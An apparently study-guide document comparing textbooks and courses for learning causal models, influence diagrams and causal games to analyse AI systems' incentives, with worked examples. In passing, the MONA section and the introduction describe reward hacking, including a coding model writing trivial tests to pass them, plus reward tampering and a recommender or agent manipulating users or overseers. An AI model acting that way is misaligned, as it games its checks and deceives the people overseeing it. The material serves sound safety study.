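# Textbooks, courses and software for learning causal models and game theory for AI safety work

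## What does a researcher need to know to analyse an AI system's incentives with causal models and games?

Causal incentive analysis is a method for working out what an AI system would gain by doing, given how its training rewards it and what it can observe and affect. The researcher draws the setup as a diagram of variables and arrows, marking which variable the system chooses and which one is its reward. The researcher can then ask which facts an optimal system's choice would depend on and which parts of the world the system would benefit from influencing. When several systems, or a system and a person, choose at once, the diagram becomes a game. The tools come from two older fields, causal modelling and game theory. Causal modelling, whose graphical form owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, deals with the effects of actions, while game theory deals with choices whose results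 depend on what others choose.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) considers a typical case, a recommender system that picks posts for a user and earns its reward from clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to shift the user's opinions to make clicks easier to win. They would like to know in advance whether the objective rewards this kind of influence. Researchers have also used causal diagrams to study deception, manipulation and reward tampering (a system altering the source of its own reward), according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026). *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* (Everitt, Hammond and colleagues) connects the method to the broader questions of what makes an advanced system safe enough to deploy and how people keep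 control as they delegate more decisions.

The analysis is descriptive, as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes. It takes an existing causal graph and identifies what an agent in that graph has an incentive to do. It doesn't measure how strong one incentive is relative to another, a limit that Everitt and colleagues state. Incentives here are defined in terms of optimal policies, so a trained network that falls well short of the optimum may not act on them.

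### Seeing and doing

A simple causal model of a garden has two variables: a sprinkler, on or off, and grass, green or brown. The sprinkler influences the grass, so an arrow runs from sprinkler to grass. Each variable has a probability distribution given its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it. The sprinkler has no parents, and P(on) = 0.3. For the grass, P(green | on) = 1 and P(green | off) = 0.3, because rain sometimes keeps the grass green when the sprinkler is off. Multiplying the distributions gives the probability of each combination: 0.3 for on and green, 0 for on and brown, 0.21 for off and green, and 0.49 for off and brown.

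A Bayesian network is a graph of variables whose arrows never form a loop, together with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows also stand for causal influence. That is a much stronger claim, because it covers what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable.

If a neighbour sees green grass, the probability that the sprinkler is on rises. The total probability of green is 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.51, so by Bayes' rule P(on) goes from 0.3 to 0.3/0.51, about 0.59. If the neighbour instead paints the grass green, the colour is no longer evidence about the sprinkler, and P(on) stays at 0.3. Pearl writes this intervention as do(grass = green). It replaces the mechanism that normally determines the grass's colour with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In general, the probability of an outcome under do(X =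 x) is the product of the usual distributions, P(v | parents of V), over all variables except X, with X fixed at x wherever it appears as a parent.

The four joint probabilities alone do not determine this answer. They would be the same if the arrow were reversed, so that the grass influences the sprinkler, with P(green) = 0.51, P(on | green) ≈ 0.59 and P(on | brown) = 0. In that network, however, painting the grass green would raise P(on) to 0.59. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Pearl's textbook *Causality*, explains that some pairs of graphs fit exactly the same observations, and only an experiment or knowledge of timing can tell them apart. This is less of a problem in incentive analysis than it might be elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues point out that the causal relationships often follow from the design of the agent and its objective.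 Engineers know what a system takes as input because they designed it.

A structural causal model has a deterministic equation for each variable and puts all the randomness in background variables. In the garden example, let rain be a background variable with probability 0.3, and let a second background variable, also with probability 0.3, switch the sprinkler on. The grass is green exactly when it has rained or the sprinkler is on. The probabilities are the same as before, but the equations also let us answer counterfactual questions, which a causal Bayesian network cannot always answer. For example, if the sprinkler was on and the grass is green, we can ask whether this particular lawn would have been green with the sprinkler off.

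### Reading independence off a graph

Real diagrams have more than two variables, and much of the work consists of deciding which variables carry information about which others. The rule for this is d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). A path is any run of connected arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Information passes along a path unless something blocks it, and every path consists of three local patterns:

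- In a chain, A → B → C, the ends are dependent until one knows B. Knowing B blocks the path.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the ends share a cause. Again, knowing B blocks the path.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, it goes the other way. The path is blocked to begin with, and knowing B, or any descendant of B, opens it.

One blocked pattern blocks the whole path. A set of known variables Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

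With a collider, unlike the other structures, knowing the common effect can make its causes dependent. Pearl's chapter gives the example of a graduate school that admits people who have either high grades or unusual musical talent. The two may be unrelated in the general population, but they are negatively correlated among the school's students, since a student with poor grades must have been admitted for musical talent.

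Pearl's extended version of the garden example provides a small test. The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler. Rain and sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. There are no other arrows.

1. Are rain and sprinkler independent once one knows the season?
2. Are they still independent if one also knows that the pavement is slippery?
3. Are season and slipperiness independent once one knows whether the pavement is wet?

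Rain and the sprinkler are independent once we know the season, because knowing it blocks the fork between them and the collider at the wet pavement blocks the only other path. They become dependent if we also learn whether the pavement is slippery, because slipperiness is a descendant of that collider and learning it reopens the path. For example, if the pavement is slippery and it has not rained, the sprinkler is more likely to have been on. Pearl concedes that readers may find it strange that slipperiness opens a path it does not lie on. Season and slipperiness are independent once we know whether the pavement is wet, because every path between them runs through the wet pavement as the middle of a chain.

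*d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a short page on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, explains the same rule more slowly. It ends by using only the arrows in a graph to predict which coefficient will be zero in a regression of one variable on three others. Readers can test this prediction by simulation.

If Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. If it does not, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution and, in practice, in almost all of them. A researcher can therefore use a graph to show that an incentive is impossible, or that some choice of parameters would produce it, but not that a particular system has it.

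### Adding agents

If a gardener controls the sprinkler, the model becomes an influence diagram, which has three sorts of node: chance nodes (usually circles), decision nodes (squares) and utility nodes (diamonds). An arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before choosing. Suppose that rain has probability 0.3, the gardener sees whether it has rained, green grass has utility 1 and running the sprinkler subtracts 0.2. The earlier P(on) = 0.3 no longer applies, because a decision node has no distribution until the agent picks a policy, a rule for choosing given what it observes. The expected utility is 0.3 for never watering, 0.8 for always watering, and 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86 for watering only when it is dry. Without seeing the weather, the gardener could get at most 0.8, so the value of information for the rain is 0.06.

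Once the agent has a policy, the influence diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network, and everything above about d-separation applies to it. The arrows in an influence diagram need not be causal, but in a causal influence diagram (CID) they all are, which makes interventions meaningful. In a CID of the recommender, the decision is the choice of posts and the utility is the clicks. The posts affect the clicks directly and through the user's later opinions. The user's original opinions affect those later opinions, and also the model of the user that the algorithm uses to choose posts.

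Everitt and colleagues restrict their results to diagrams with one decision. Such diagrams can represent supervised learning, bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) and also reinforcement learning, if one treats the choice of a whole policy as the decision.

A causal game is a causal influence diagram (CID) with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives a hiring example. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. Getting the job raises the worker's utility by 5. Going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2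 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. In the diagram, one arrow runs from temperament to the worker's decision and another from the worker's decision to the firm's. There is no arrow from temperament to the firm's decision because the firm can't observe temperament.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Hammond and colleagues find three kinds here:

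- Nobody goes to university, and the firm hires people without degrees. The worker can expect 5.
- Everybody goes. The firm hires graduates, and would hire a non-graduate at most three times in five. The worker can expect 3.5.
- Lazy workers stay away and hard workers go half the time. The firm hires all graduates and four in five of the rest. The worker can expect 4.

The mixed equilibrium is worth checking by hand. A hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 0.8 × 5 = 4 without, so has no reason to prefer either. A third of the non-graduates are hard-working. The firm's expected payoff from hiring a random non-graduate is 3/3 − 4/3 = −1/3, and its expected payoff from rejecting one is also −1/3, so the firm is willing to randomise too.

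In this game, as in the garden example, observing an action and forcing it give different expected payoffs. Only hard workers go to university in the mixed equilibrium, so the expected payoff given that a worker is observed there is 4. If a worker is forced to go without the firm's knowledge, the worker is lazy half the time, and the expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, give a starker example about military deterrence. In the equilibrium they pick, a state sends explicit threats only when it is strong. Its expected utility is 1 given that an explicit threat is observed, but 0 if its allies force it to send one regardless of its strength.

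Games also require a distinction that the sprinkler example doesn't, between interventions made before and after agents choose their policies. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university. If the firm has already chosen its policy and doesn't hear of the lottery, the intervention is post-policy, and the worker's expected payoff, starting from the mixed equilibrium, is 3.75. If the firm knows about the lottery when it chooses its policy, the intervention is pre-policy. A degree then carries no information about temperament, so the firm does best to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. For an AI system, the closest equivalent is probably whether a change comes before or after training.

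### Nine kinds of model

The models described so far fit into a grid by Hammond and colleagues, which sorts models by the kind of question they can be used to answer (rows) and the number of agents (columns).

| | No agent | One agent | Many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational (what does seeing X suggest about Y?) | Bayesian network | Influence diagram | Multi-agent influence diagram |
| Interventional (what happens to Y if somebody sets X?) | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram | Causal game |
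| Counterfactual (what would Y have been, given what did happen?) | Structural causal model | Structural causal influence model | Structural causal game |

The models in each row of the table require more assumptions than those in the row above, and they can do everything those models can. Every structural causal model is also a causal Bayesian network, and every causal Bayesian network is also a Bayesian network. The first step to the right adds one agent's decisions and utilities, and the second adds other agents' decisions and utilities.

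A newcomer can spend most of their time on the middle row. Everitt and colleagues need the bottom row to define their incentive concepts, because those definitions depend on what would have happened under a different decision or a different value of some variable. But their tests for whether an incentive can arise use only the arrows of the CID. Benthall and Lujan have added two rows, one for models with open inputs and one for processes that repeat over time. Their examples come from economics, and a learner can leave these rows for later.

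Terminology varies more between papers than it does in the table. Everitt and colleagues use "CID" for the graph alone and call it a structural causal influence model once equations are added. Hammond and colleagues include the numerical parameters in their definition of a causal game. They also write "strategy" when the game is a tree and "policy" when it is a diagram, while Vonk and colleagues write "strategy" for both. These differences are minor, but a self-taught reader can easily spend an afternoon sorting them out.

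### Five tasks

Knowing the definitions is not the same as being able to use them, so a comparison of books and courses needs some test of use. Working fluency here means being able to do the following without help:

1. Draw a CID from a written description of a training setup.
2. Decide d-separation questions on a graph.
3. Apply a graphical criterion (a test on the graph alone that says whether some choice of numbers could produce a given incentive) and say what follows for the system.
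4. Turn a two-agent diagram into a game and find its equilibria.
5. Check the result with numbers in code, and name the assumption it rests on.

We chose this standard for this report, and the field has not adopted it. A researcher who wants to prove new theorems would need to know much more, and one who only wants to follow the safety papers could manage with less.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example of the drawing and the criterion in research. It addresses reward hacking that takes several steps. For instance, a coding model that writes its own tests can write trivial ones and then pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be.

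The MONA paper draws ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA as causal influence diagrams (CIDs) and looks for instrumental control incentives, which exist where an agent can raise its utility by influencing some variable. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, directed paths lead from the present action through later states to later rewards, which shows that the agent can have such an incentive. MONA removes the later rewards from the objective, and this also removes the incentive to control them.

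Saying what follows from the path takes more care than finding it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that, under MONA, training no longer gives the agent an incentive to prepare hacks for later steps, but the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. They add that removing the first incentive does not guarantee the absence of multi-step hacks. A learner who can draw the diagram but concludes that MONA stops reward hacking has not passed the third task.

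The hiring story is about the right size for the fourth. The worker's policy must cover two temperaments and the firm's must cover two observations, so each side has four deterministic policies and the diagram can be written as a table of sixteen cells. Three of the cells are equilibria. In two of them nobody goes, and they differ only in what the firm would do if it met a graduate. In the third, everybody goes. The mixed equilibrium isn't in the table, and finding it takes an indifference argument like the one above.

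Code is useful partly for catching mistakes and partly for showing the limits of what the graph can establish. If a simulation shows an incentive that a sound graphical criterion rules out, either the code or the graph is wrong. But the criterion can allow an incentive that the simulation doesn't show, because incentives also depend on the payoffs. For example, if the gardener's water is free, the best policy is to run the sprinkler in all weather, so the value of observing the rain falls from 0.06 to zero even though the graph is unchanged.

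Naming the assumption seems the easiest step to skip. The assumption may be a number, such as the share p of hard workers. When nobody has a degree, hiring a random non-graduate earns the firm 5p − 2 and rejecting one earns −p, so the equilibrium in which nobody goes to university exists only if p is at least a third. The assumption may also concern the arrows in the model, such as the claim that no other input gives the hiring system access to temperament, or it may concern what the agents know. Hammond and colleagues assume that all the agents know the numbers in the game, which is a strong assumption for a real firm or model.

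This comparison is for machine learning researchers who are comfortable with conditional probability and Bayes' rule, write Python, and know what a policy and a reward are in reinforcement learning. They don't need to know any causality or game theory to start. Knowing reinforcement learning helps because actions and rewards correspond fairly directly to decision and utility nodes. It can also mislead, because a reinforcement learner usually has to discover its environment by trial and error, while the agents in these diagrams choose as if they already understood theirs. The research papers require more background. Hammond and colleagues assume basic familiarity with both probabilistic graphical models and game theory, and review the two in a few dense pages.

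## Which causality book should be read, and how much of it?

A machine learning researcher can learn most of the causal material from less than half of *Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), a short textbook usually known by its subtitle. About fifty pages of Pearl's much longer *Causality* (2000) give the exact definitions behind the incentive papers. Much of the rest of both books is about drawing causal conclusions from data, which researchers seldom have to do when they draw a graph from a system's design.

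The Causal Incentives Working Group, whose papers include *Agent Incentives* and *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, gives similar but less selective advice. It recommends *The Book of Why* (Pearl and Mackenzie, 2018) as an accessible start, then the *Primer* for the formal frameworks and exercises, then *Causality* for depth. The group warns that *Causality* is difficult and picks out chapters 1, 3 and 7.

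The group's members use these tools in their own research, so their advice deserves some weight. But it is only a few sentences long, gives no reasons for choosing the three chapters, and isn't aimed at readers who already know probability. The newest papers on the group's list date from 2024, so the absence of later textbooks doesn't mean the group rejected them. Colorado State University (2026) lists the same first two books in the same order for a spring 2026 course on causal analysis in the geosciences, which is mild independent support from a field with different needs.

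### What the recommended chapters contain

Pearl and Mackenzie's book is for the general public. The first chapter introduces the "ladder of causation", whose three rungs match the three rows of Hammond and colleagues' grid of models, and the eighth chapter covers counterfactuals. Much of the rest is history and puzzles, including the long dispute over smoking and cancer. The book runs to about 370 pages and has no exercises. Anyone who followed the sprinkler and painted-grass examples already knows its central idea, so it's the easiest of the three to skip.

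For practice, the book to start with is *Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer*. Wiley lists it at 156 pages, recommends it to beginners in statistics and notes that questions follow each section. A reader who knows Bayes' rule can skip section 1.3, which spends seventeen pages on probability and regression, and begin at 1.4 with graphs and structural causal models. Chapter 2 explains chains, forks and colliders separately before combining them into d-separation. This is gentler than *Causality*, which covers all of d-separation in about four pages. Sections 3.1 and 3.2 cover interventions, and the first part of chapter 4 covers counterfactuals.

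Section 3.5 is two pages long and easy to miss, but it is the closest the *Primer* comes to discussing a policy. It covers conditional interventions, where the value one sets depends on something one has observed, as when a gardener waters only in dry weather. To find the probability of green grass under that rule, one works out the effect of the chosen setting for each kind of weather and takes the weighted average: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1. The *Primer* has no utility nodes, so it doesn't address which rule is best.

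The book has no answer section either, which is a nuisance for anyone studying alone. Readers can easily check their d-separation answers by drawing the graph in DAGitty, an online tool. Ness's *Causal AI Book*, the companion web page to a 2025 textbook, lists DAGitty alongside functions in the Python libraries NetworkX and pgmpy that do the same job. Anyone using a second-hand copy of the *Primer* will also need the corrections that Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2020) put online, unless the copy is the revised 2021 reprint.

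The second edition of *Causality* (2009) has 484 pages and no exercises. The working group's three chapters take up 140 of those pages and are not equally useful for this purpose.

Chapter 1 is the most useful. After some probability theory, it covers Bayesian networks, d-separation, causal Bayesian networks, functional causal models (Pearl's name there for structural causal models) and counterfactuals. Chapter 3 starts with ten good pages on interventions, then covers confounding, the do-calculus (a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain do) and tests of whether data can determine an effect. The first thirteen pages of Chapter 7 define causal models and counterfactuals precisely and show how to compute them. The other forty or so pages cover applications, axioms and comparisons with rival accounts, including that of the philosopher David Lewis.

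Sections 1.2 to 1.4, 3.2 and 7.1, 49 pages in total, are enough for the five tasks. Section 4.2, a single page on conditional actions and stochastic policies, is also worth reading, although chapter 4 isn't on the group's list. The group may rate chapter 3 so highly because its members prove new theorems. The chapter is a good example of how to turn a question about probabilities into a test on a graph, and a researcher who wants to invent graphical criteria should read all of it.

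### Why most of a causality book can wait

In the *Preface to the First Edition* of *Causality*, Pearl (2013) asks what evidence would justify inferring that one thing causes another, and what we can conclude once we have accepted some causal information. Incentive analysis belongs under the second question. It is an easy special case because the modeller supplies the graph and any probabilities the analysis needs, whereas most textbook readers have data and at best a graph.

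Suppose a website has records of 1,000 visits, half of them by sports fans. Its current system shows a sports post to 80% of the fans and 20% of everyone else. Fans click on a sports post 60% of the time and other visitors 20% of the time. The records then show 240 clicks from 400 visits by fans who saw a sports post, and 20 clicks from 100 visits by others who saw one. The click rate is 260/500, or 52%. But if the site showed everybody a sports post, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%. The recorded rate is higher because the current system shows sports posts mostly to fans.

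Identification is the problem of whether anyone could work out the 40% from the graph and an unlimited number of such records. If the records show who is a fan, this is possible. Pearl's back-door criterion, a test on the graph, justifies averaging the groups' click rates, with each weighted by the group's share of all visitors. If the records don't show who is a fan, it is impossible, because different assumptions about the hidden groups would fit the same records and give a different rate.

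Estimation means getting a good answer from limited, noisy records. Inverse probability weighting, for instance, divides the clicks from each group by that group's chance of seeing the post. Here that gives 240/0.8 + 20/0.2 = 400 clicks per 1,000 visits, which is 40% again.

A modeller who has drawn the diagram and written down its probabilities needs neither technique. They can get the 40% from the definition of an intervention, by removing the system's rule for choosing posts and multiplying the remaining probabilities. If the choice of posts is a decision node, there is no rule to remove.

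Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) make much the same distinction in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. They note that standard planning algorithms can find the best policy when the parameters of the environment are known in advance, and they mention influence diagrams as a framework for that kind of planning. They mainly cover what to do when the parameters are unknown and the agent has to learn.

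*Causal Inference: What If*, a free textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, is one book on the far side of that line. It teaches readers who have patient records how to estimate the size of a treatment's effect. Chapters 3 and 4 of *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) briefly cover similar ground, including regression, randomised trials, inverse probability weighting, matching and instrumental variables. This material is worth knowing, but it helps very little with the five tasks.

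Causal discovery tries to learn the arrows of a causal graph from data. Engineers who built a training setup already know most of its arrows. Chapter 2 of *Causality* covers causal discovery, but the working group leaves that chapter off its list. *Elements of Causal Inference*, by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, makes learning models from data one of its two main themes.

One exception is a researcher who wants to know how far a deployed recommender shifts opinions. That is an estimation problem, and probably an identification problem as well, and the place to begin is Section 3.3 of the *Primer*, on the back-door criterion. The section is also good practice in d-separation, which is a fair reason for other readers to read it too. Another exception is a researcher who studies a trained system without knowing whether it contains an agent, and so can't simply write the graph down. *Discovering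 Agents*, one of the papers on the Causal Incentives list, deals with that case.

### Two models that a trial can't tell apart

Counterfactuals need careful reading because the definition of a response incentive depends on them, though they are probably the part of these books that a machine learning researcher is most tempted to skim. Pearl's first chapter has a small example of what counterfactuals add.

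In a medical trial, a fair coin u1 decides whether a patient gets a treatment (x = 1) or not (x = 0). The patient then dies (y = 1) or survives (y = 0). A second fair coin, u2, stands for everything else that affects the outcome. Consider two possible sets of equations:

- Model 1: x = u1 and y = u2.
- Model 2: x = u1 and y = x·u2 + (1 − x)(1 − u2).

In model 1 the treatment has no effect. In model 2, patients with u2 = 1 die if treated and survive if not, while patients with u2 = 0 survive only if treated. Yet both models give P(y = 1 | do(x)) = 0.5 for either value of x and a probability of one quarter for each combination of x and y. A trial that records only x and y therefore can't distinguish the models, however many patients it enrols.

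Now take a patient who was treated and died. Would this patient have survived without the treatment? The calculation has three steps.

1. Update: use what happened to revise the probabilities of the background variables. In both models, x = 1 and y = 1 together imply that u1 = 1 and u2 = 1.
2. Intervene: replace the equation for x with x = 0 and leave the equation for y alone.
3. Predict: compute y from the altered equations and the updated background variables. Model 1 gives y = u2 = 1, so the patient would have died anyway. Model 2 gives y = 1 − u2 = 0, so the patient would have survived.

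The chance of surviving untreated is therefore 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. A population that mixes the two kinds of patient can produce any value in between with the same trial results.

The update is trivial in this example because the evidence determines how both coins landed. The garden example takes more thought. The first section asked whether a lawn that was green with the sprinkler on would have been green with it off. A running sprinkler guarantees green grass, so the colour is no evidence about rain, whose probability stays at 0.3. With the sprinkler off, the grass is green only if it has rained, so the answer is 0.3. If we know only that the grass is green, the probability of rain rises to 0.3/0.51, about 0.59, and this is also the probability that the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. A plain intervention ignores what happened to this particular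 lawn and gives 0.3.

The trial can also become a decision problem, in which a doctor chooses x after a test reveals u2, and utility is 1 if the patient survives. In model 1 the test has no value, because expected utility is 0.5 whatever the doctor does. In model 2 the doctor can save everybody by treating only the patients with u2 = 0, so the value of information is 0.5. That is the only optimal policy, and it makes the treatment depend on u2, so u2 has a response incentive. In model 1 u2 has no response incentive, because treating everyone is also optimal.

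A causal Bayesian network fitted to the original trial would need no arrow from treatment to survival, so an analysis based on that graph would miss the incentive. A trial that also recorded u2 would reveal the difference.

### How the books teach the three steps

Section 7.1 of *Causality* has the most exact treatment of counterfactuals. Pearl defines them, evaluates them first in deterministic and then in probabilistic cases, and ends with the twin network method. This method uses two copies of the graph, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, which share background variables. One enters the evidence in the first copy, makes the intervention in the second, and computes the answer with ordinary Bayesian network inference.

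The *Primer* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell) is easier to learn from. It works through an example about one individual before setting out the three steps in general, and leaves nondeterministic counterfactuals until afterwards. Booksellers quote a review that praises its study questions and the way it links structural models to counterfactuals, though publishers tend to choose favorable quotations.

*Causal AI*, Ness's 2025 Manning textbook with Python code, covers the same topic in two chapters. Chapter 8 introduces counterfactuals as parallel worlds, and chapter 9 turns the three steps into a general algorithm, with notebooks to run. Ness explains in the welcome note that simulating hard ideas in code made them easier to understand. Readers who learn the same way may find these chapters easier than Pearl's notation.

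Cho explains how to compute a counterfactual in one paragraph. One draws many samples from the model, keeps the noise values from the samples that match what happened, and reruns the model with some variables changed. This is intuitive for anyone who has done rejection sampling, but Cho's wording could mislead. Cho writes that the remaining variables keep their original values, which is right only for variables that the change doesn't affect. Everything downstream of the change has to be recomputed.

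The difference matters a great deal in incentive analysis. Suppose a recommender's posts x shift a user's opinion m, with m = 2x + u1, and both affect the number of clicks, y = x + 3m + u2. We observe x = 1, m = 2 and y = 8, so the update gives u1 = 0 and u2 = 1. Had x been 0, the opinion would have been 0 and the user would have clicked once. Had x been 0 with the opinion held at 2, the user would have clicked seven times. The six extra clicks come from changing the user's opinion, which is the effect the analysis is meant to find.

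Cho's two-model example makes a weaker point than Pearl's. In one model an input affects an output through two intermediate variables, and in the other through one. Cho concludes that the output has the same distribution given the input in both. The printed equations don't quite give that result, because the first model counts the input once along each path, so its output rises by two for each unit of input. Halving the input's effect along each path fixes this. The repaired pair shows that a good predictive model can leave the mechanism undetermined. But because the effects are additive, raising the input by one would have raised the output by one in every case, in either repaired model. The two models therefore agree on that counterfactual as well, and a reader who stops there won't see why anyone needs the bottom row of the grid.

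### Alternatives to the *Primer*

Ness's book is the main alternative for people who learn by programming. It has 520 pages, costs $59.99 as an e-book and uses PyTorch and Pyro, a library for probabilistic models. Ness expects readers to know how to script a data analysis and to know basic probability, which the book reviews. Chapters 3, 4 and 6 to 9 cover graphs, testing a graph against data, structural models, interventions and counterfactuals. Readers can leave chapters 10 and 11, on identification and a workflow for estimating effects, for later.

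Chapter 12 of Ness's book covers decisions and reinforcement learning, which is unusual among these books. Ness also lists Hammond and colleagues' paper on causal games among the references on the companion page. That directs readers to the right literature, but it doesn't replace exercises on games.

Three of the options are free. Cho wrote about 80 pages of notes for master's and doctoral students at New York University who knew basic machine learning but no causal inference. The first two chapters, about twenty pages, cover graphical models, structural models, confounders and colliders, and the lab materials are online. Cho calls the notes very thin and no more than a signpost, which is fair, but they are worth an evening before starting the *Primer*. *Causal Inference in AI Education* (Forney and Mueller, 2022) offers short introductions that teachers can add to an ordinary AI course,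 since most AI curricula leave causality out.

The third book, *Elements of Causal Inference*, is open access and just under 300 pages long. Chapter 3 introduces structural causal models with two variables, chapter 6 extends them to many, and both chapters end with problems. The book is terser and more mathematical than the *Primer*. A reader with a strong background in statistical learning could use those two chapters instead and skip most of the rest, unless they become interested in causal discovery for its own sake.

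Elias Bareinboim's *Causal Artificial Intelligence* may eventually change this comparison. In the September talk *Towards Causal AI*, Bareinboim (2026) still called the textbook forthcoming and directed listeners to an online draft. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, which came out in June, describes itself as part of a book, probably this one. Bareinboim and colleagues begin with background on structural causal models, then cover learning from another agent's records, choosing where to intervene, and imitation learning. Reinforcement learning researchers will recognise these problems, but they are about how an agent should learn, while incentive analysis is about what an agent would do once it had learned.

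| Book | Length and access | Assumes | Exercises | Chapters for the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl and Mackenzie, *The Book of Why* | About 370 pages, paid | Nothing technical | None | 1 and 8, both optional |
| Pearl and colleagues, the *Primer* | 156 pages, paid; chapter 1 free on Pearl's website | Very little | After each section, no answers in the book | 1.4–2.4, 3.1–3.2, 3.5, 4.1–4.3.1 |
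| Pearl, *Causality* | 484 pages, paid; some first-edition sections free on Pearl's website | Probability, patience with proofs | None | 1.2–1.4, 3.2, 7.1 |
| Peters and colleagues, *Elements of Causal Inference* | Just under 300 pages, free | Probability and some statistics | At the ends of chapters | 3 and 6 |
| Ness, *Causal AI* | 520 pages, $59.99 | Python, basic probability | Notebooks | 3, 4, 6–9, 12 |
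| Cho, lecture notes | About 80 pages, free | Basic machine learning | Lab materials | 1 and 2 |

The sections listed for the *Primer* come to 46 pages. Together with those from *Causality*, they are enough for the second task, deciding d-separation questions, and they provide the definitions of intervention and counterfactual needed for the third. They cover only part of the first task, because they teach a reader to draw chance variables and arrows but not decisions or utilities. They don't cover the fourth, finding the equilibria of a game. For the fifth, a few of Ness's notebooks are better preparation than reading more Pearl.

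## What does Koller and Friedman's book add, and is a graphical models course worth the time?

*Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Koller and Friedman, 2009) covers the decisions and utilities that the causality books leave out. This material takes up about twenty of the book's 1,270 pages (MIT Press, 2009), near the end. Those pages, or a free substitute, are worth reading. Koller's online course takes far longer, but a researcher who only wants to analyse incentives can stop after an hour or so of its videos.

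### Which parts of the book to read

A probabilistic graphical model is a probability distribution that comes with a graph, and Bayesian networks are one kind. Koller and Friedman spend 242 pages on representation (how a graph encodes a distribution), 410 on inference (computing probabilities from the graph) and 312 on learning (fitting the numbers or the graph to data). The last part, "Actions and Decisions", has 124 pages, with a chapter each on causality, utilities and structured decision problems.

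For incentive analysis, the useful sections are these:

- Sections 3.2 and 3.3 (27 pages) cover Bayesian networks and d-separation. Anyone who has done the exercises in Pearl's *Primer* can skip them.
- Sections 21.1, 21.2 and 21.6.1 (11 pages) cover interventions, causal models and twin networks. They repeat material in Pearl's *Causality*.
- Sections 22.1.1, 23.1, 23.2, 23.4.1, 23.5.1 and 23.7 (21 pages) cover expected utility, decision trees, influence diagrams, the best rule for a single decision, and the value of information. This is the new material.

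The reader's guide in the book's introduction groups sections into units, but the "Decision Making" unit leaves out Section 23.7, which covers the value of information. A learner who follows the guide will therefore miss the five pages that bear most directly on incentives.

Most of the rest of the book can wait. Approximate inference is for networks too large to solve exactly, and the diagrams in incentive papers rarely have more than about a dozen nodes. Parameter and structure learning start from data, as do the estimation and discovery chapters in the causality books. The chapters on Gaussian and hybrid networks deal with continuous variables, but *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) defines its incentives only for variables with finitely many values. Undirected models have no arrows, so they can't represent which variable influences which.

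### The umbrella problem

The usual classroom example of an influence diagram is the decision whether to take an umbrella. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Sequential Decisions*, a section of their free online AI textbook, give rain a probability of 0.3 and use these utilities:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 70 | 20 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 100 |

The diagram has a chance node for the weather, a decision node for the umbrella and a utility node. Arrows run from the weather and the umbrella to the utility. How well the agent can do depends on whether any arrows point into the decision node.

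With no arrow into the decision, the agent has no information about the weather, so it must make the same choice whether or not it rains. Taking the umbrella gives an expected utility of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35, and leaving it gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the best choice is to leave it.

Adding an arrow from the weather to the decision gives the agent perfect information about the weather. The agent then takes the umbrella when it rains and leaves it otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 = 91. The value of this information is 91 − 70 = 21.

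Suppose instead that the agent sees a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. The diagram gets a forecast node, with one arrow from the weather to the forecast and another from the forecast to the decision. The first step is to find the probability of each combination of forecast and weather. The second is to work out how much each action contributes to expected utility under each forecast.

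| Forecast | P(forecast and rain) | P(forecast and dry) | Take | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.24 × 70 + 0.14 × 20 = 19.6 | 0.14 × 100 = 14 |
| Dry | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.06 × 70 + 0.56 × 20 = 15.4 | 0.56 × 100 = 56 |

The agent should take the umbrella if the forecast is rain and leave it if the forecast is dry. These contributions already include the probability of each forecast, so the expected utility is their sum, 19.6 + 56 = 75.6. The forecast is worth 75.6 − 70 = 5.6.

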